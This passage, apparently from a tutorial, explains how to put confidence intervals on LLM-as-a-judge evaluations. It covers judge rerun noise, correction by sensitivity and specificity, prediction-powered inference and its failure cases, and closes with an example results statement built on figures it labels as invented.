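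Many models on a large leaderboard have nearly the same score. Dalerci, Michael and colleagues (2026) ranked 39 models in *MÖVE* on German public-sector tasks such as summarising documents and answering questions. To test their judge, GPT-4o mini, they had it score a sample of 200 outputs per task ten times, at temperature zero with a fixed seed. The 95% intervals for the average scores were between 0.009 and 0.021 wide on a scale from 0 to 1. This noise is too small to make a weak model look like a strong one, because the models' scores ranged from 0.46 to 0.78 on summarisation and from 0.49 to 0.70 on question answering. But neighbouring models are on average only 0.006 to 0.008 apart, which is less than the width of the intervals.

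Dalerci and colleagues also calculated intervals that reflect the choice of items. On question answering, only 2 of the 38 pairs of neighbouring models had intervals that didn't overlap, and 15 models had intervals that overlapped with the leader's. They recommend reading the ranking as broad tiers. That is sensible, but requiring intervals not to overlap is stricter than necessary, because two 95% intervals can overlap even when the difference between the scores is significant. The models also answered the same items, so paired differences would probably separate more of them.

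The variation between reruns of one judge also understates how much scores depend on the choice of judge. When Dalerci and colleagues had three models judge the same outputs, scores varied two to four times as much between judges as between runs of GPT-4o mini.

### Correcting the rate for judge error

All the intervals so far surround the judge's rate, which may differ from the true one. The earlier refund judge, which caught 90% of violations and passed 95% of acceptable answers, flagged 9.25% of answers when only 5% broke the policy. If θ is the true violation rate, the flagged share q is

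q = sensitivity × θ + (1 − specificity) × (1 − θ)

Solving for θ gives

θ = (q + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

For the refund judge this is (0.0925 + 0.95 − 1) / (0.90 + 0.95 − 1) = 0.0425 / 0.85, or 5%. Epidemiologists have used this correction since 1978 to estimate how common a disease is from an imperfect test.

Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, apply it to language-model judges. Sensitivity and specificity are themselves estimates from a limited number of human labels, so the interval has to include their uncertainty:

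Var(θ) = [q(1 − q)/n + (1 − θ)² × spec(1 − spec)/m₀ + θ² × sens(1 − sens)/m₁] / (sens + spec − 1)²

Here n is the number of outputs with only a judge's verdict, m₀ is the number that humans labelled acceptable, and m₁ is the number that humans labelled as violations.

Suppose the judge checks 1,000 answers, and its error rates were estimated from 100 acceptable answers and 50 violations. Treating those rates as exact gives an interval of 2.9% to 7.1% for the violation rate, while the full formula gives 0% to about 10%. Nearly all the extra width comes from uncertainty about specificity, because a small error in the false-alarm rate affects the 95% of answers that are acceptable. Labelling 400 acceptable answers instead of 100 would narrow the interval to between 1.8% and 8.2%. Labelling 500 violations instead of 50 would hardly change it, though it would help to estimate how many violations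 the judge misses.

In simulations with 1,000 test items and 200 labels, Lee and colleagues' intervals contained the true value close to 95% of the time. Intervals around the raw judge rate almost never did, except at a few values of θ where the two kinds of error cancelled out. Lee and colleagues also identify cases where the correction isn't worth making. On Chatbot Arena, none of the seven judges they tested, including Claude Opus 4.6, was accurate enough for a corrected estimate to beat the rate among the human labels alone.

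### Combining many verdicts with a few labels

*Prediction-powered inference* uses the human labels more efficiently. It starts from the rate that people found in a random labelled sample and adjusts it using the judge:

estimate = human rate + λ × (judge's rate on the unlabelled outputs − judge's rate on the labelled outputs)

Suppose people find violations in 5% of 400 answers, and the judge flags 11% of those answers but only 9.25% of 10,000 others. The labelled sample then probably contains more violations than the other answers do, so the estimate should be lower than 5%, and the weight λ determines how much lower. At λ = 0 the method ignores the judge. At λ = 1 it takes the judge's rate on the 10,000 answers and subtracts the judge's average excess over the human labels. People usually choose the λ that minimizes the estimate's variance.

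In *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation*, Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026) derive the variance for yes-or-no verdicts. They prove that in large samples even the version with λ = 1 has a smaller variance than the correction based on sensitivity and specificity, and that the best λ gives the lowest variance possible from the same data. The table shows the results of applying their formulas to the refund judge, with 400 random labels and 10,000 unlabelled answers.

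| Method | Standard error | Average error |
|---|---|---|
| Raw judge rate | 0.3 points | +4.25 points |
| Human labels only | 1.1 points | 0 |
| Correction by sensitivity and specificity | 1.4 points | about 0 |
| Prediction-powered inference, λ = 1 | 1.2 points | 0 |
| Prediction-powered inference, best λ (0.46) | 0.85 points | about 0 |

Two of the methods that use the judge do worse than ignoring it, because this judge raises about as many false alarms as there are violations. With the best λ, combining the judge with the 400 labels gives an estimate about as precise as 660 labels would give without a judge.

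*AutoEval Done Right* (2024) was an early application of the method to model evaluation. Divekar (2026), in *Statistically Reliable LLM-Based Ranking Evaluation via Prediction-Powered Inference*, measured the gain on a shopping search benchmark when estimating what share of the top four results were relevant. With 30 human-labelled queries alone, the standard error was 4.45 points. Adding Claude 3 Sonnet's judgements of 60,000 queries reduced it to 3.50, about the same as using 48 human-labelled queries alone. Judging 3,000 queries worked almost as well, because by then the small number of human labels was the main limit on precision.

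Divekar also used 100 human labels and 8,400 judgements to rank three versions of a live search system. The judge's raw scores were too high for all three versions and did not distinguish between them. A trial with real customers confirmed Divekar's ranking, and the top version raised daily sales by about 4%. This is encouraging, but it is only one comparison.

Arawjo (2026), in *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results*, gives rules of thumb for when a judge is worth adding. The squared correlation between its scores and human scores should be at least 0.4, and a judge below 0.2 is too poor to use. The refund judge just passes, at 0.41. Arawjo's software also requires at least 15 human labels to calculate anything.

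The correction is still necessary when a judge agrees well with people. In Arawjo's simulations, significance tests on raw judge scores found differences that didn't exist, and for many measures of agreement on numerical scores, this risk was highest when agreement was "almost perfect". This is probably because a judge with little random noise produces narrow intervals, so even a small bias looks significant.

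### When the correction fails

Both methods depend on how the evaluator collected the labels. Prediction-powered inference in this form needs labels for a random sample of the test outputs. Suppose the evaluator instead labels 100 violations and 100 acceptable answers, as one might to measure sensitivity. The judge flags 95 of these 200, or 47.5%, while people flag 50%. With λ = 1, the method adds the difference of 2.5 percentage points to the judge's rate on the test outputs, which raises the estimate from 9.25% to 11.75%, further from the true 5%. The correction by sensitivity and specificity still works on such a sample, as Lee and colleagues point out, if the judge makes the same errors on it as on the test outputs.

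That condition often fails when an evaluator reuses one system's error rates for another. Suppose bots A and B both break the policy in 5% of answers, but B apologises at length in ways that the judge misclassifies as promises, so the judge's specificity is 0.95 on A and 0.90 on B. The judge flags 14% of B's answers. Correcting that figure with A's error rates gives B a violation rate of 10.6%, about twice A's.

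Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, found a worse case in real data. Two judges marked answers by Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 7B to biology questions from MMLU-Pro. Gemma 3's true accuracy was 4.8 percentage points higher, but both judges were much worse at marking its answers than Qwen's. The table shows Gemma 3's estimated lead in percentage points, with 95% intervals.

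| Method | Judge: Mistral Large | Judge: Gemma 4 31B |
|---|---|---|
| Raw verdicts | −12.7 (−17.3 to −7.9) | −11.5 (−16.5 to −6.3) |
| Correction, one set of error rates for both models | −33.0 (−49.3 to −19.4) | −21.8 (−34.1 to −11.7) |
| Correction, separate error rates | −0.2 (−63.5 to +52.8) | −6.6 (−64.1 to +34.6) |
| Prediction-powered inference, separate labels | +14.9 (+5.9 to +23.7) | +13.7 (+4.2 to +22.4) |

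Using the same error rates for both models made the estimate less accurate than the raw result, and the true value lay well outside its interval. This happened because the correction divides by sensitivity + specificity − 1, which Fiedler calls J, and a small J magnifies any mismatch in the error rates. For Mistral Large, J was 0.38 on Qwen's answers and 0.09 on Gemma 3's. Prediction-powered inference got the direction right but overstated the lead.

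A shared correction can mislead even when the judge's error rates don't differ significantly between models. On maths questions, the difference in J between the two models was not significant for either judge, and their true accuracies were within 0.3 points. With Mistral Large as the judge, the shared correction still put Gemma 3 behind by 8.9 points (interval 3.0 to 15.6). Each system in a comparison therefore needs its own labels, and if J is low for any of them, the evaluator should make a weaker claim or find a better judge.

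### A complete results statement

Fiedler recommends that a report name the correction, give the judge's error rates with intervals, and explain which kinds of randomness the main interval covers. A report that compares systems should also give the paired difference with its own interval, and J for each system. The statement below does this for the refund bot alone, using invented figures.

> The bot broke the refund policy in an estimated 5.0% of answers (95% confidence interval 3.3% to 6.7%). The evaluators drew 10,400 questions at random from October's customer chats, and the bot answered each once. Three people labelled a random 400 of the answers without seeing the judge's verdicts, and by majority vote found that 20 broke the policy. The judge was the 1 October 2026 version of Model X, run once on every answer at medium effort with prompt 4. It flagged 9.25% of the 10,000 unlabelled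 answers. On the labelled ones it caught 18 of 20 violations (sensitivity 90%, interval 70% to 97%) and passed 361 of 380 acceptable answers (specificity 95%, interval 92% to 97%). A second run on the labelled answers changed 3% of verdicts. Six replies remained unreadable after one retry and count as flags. The estimate combines verdicts and labels by prediction-powered inference with a weight of 0.46. Its interval covers uncertainty from the choice of questions, the variation in the bot's answers and the judge's verdicts, and the size of the labelled sample. It does not cover mistakes that the three annotators share, or changes in what customers ask after October.
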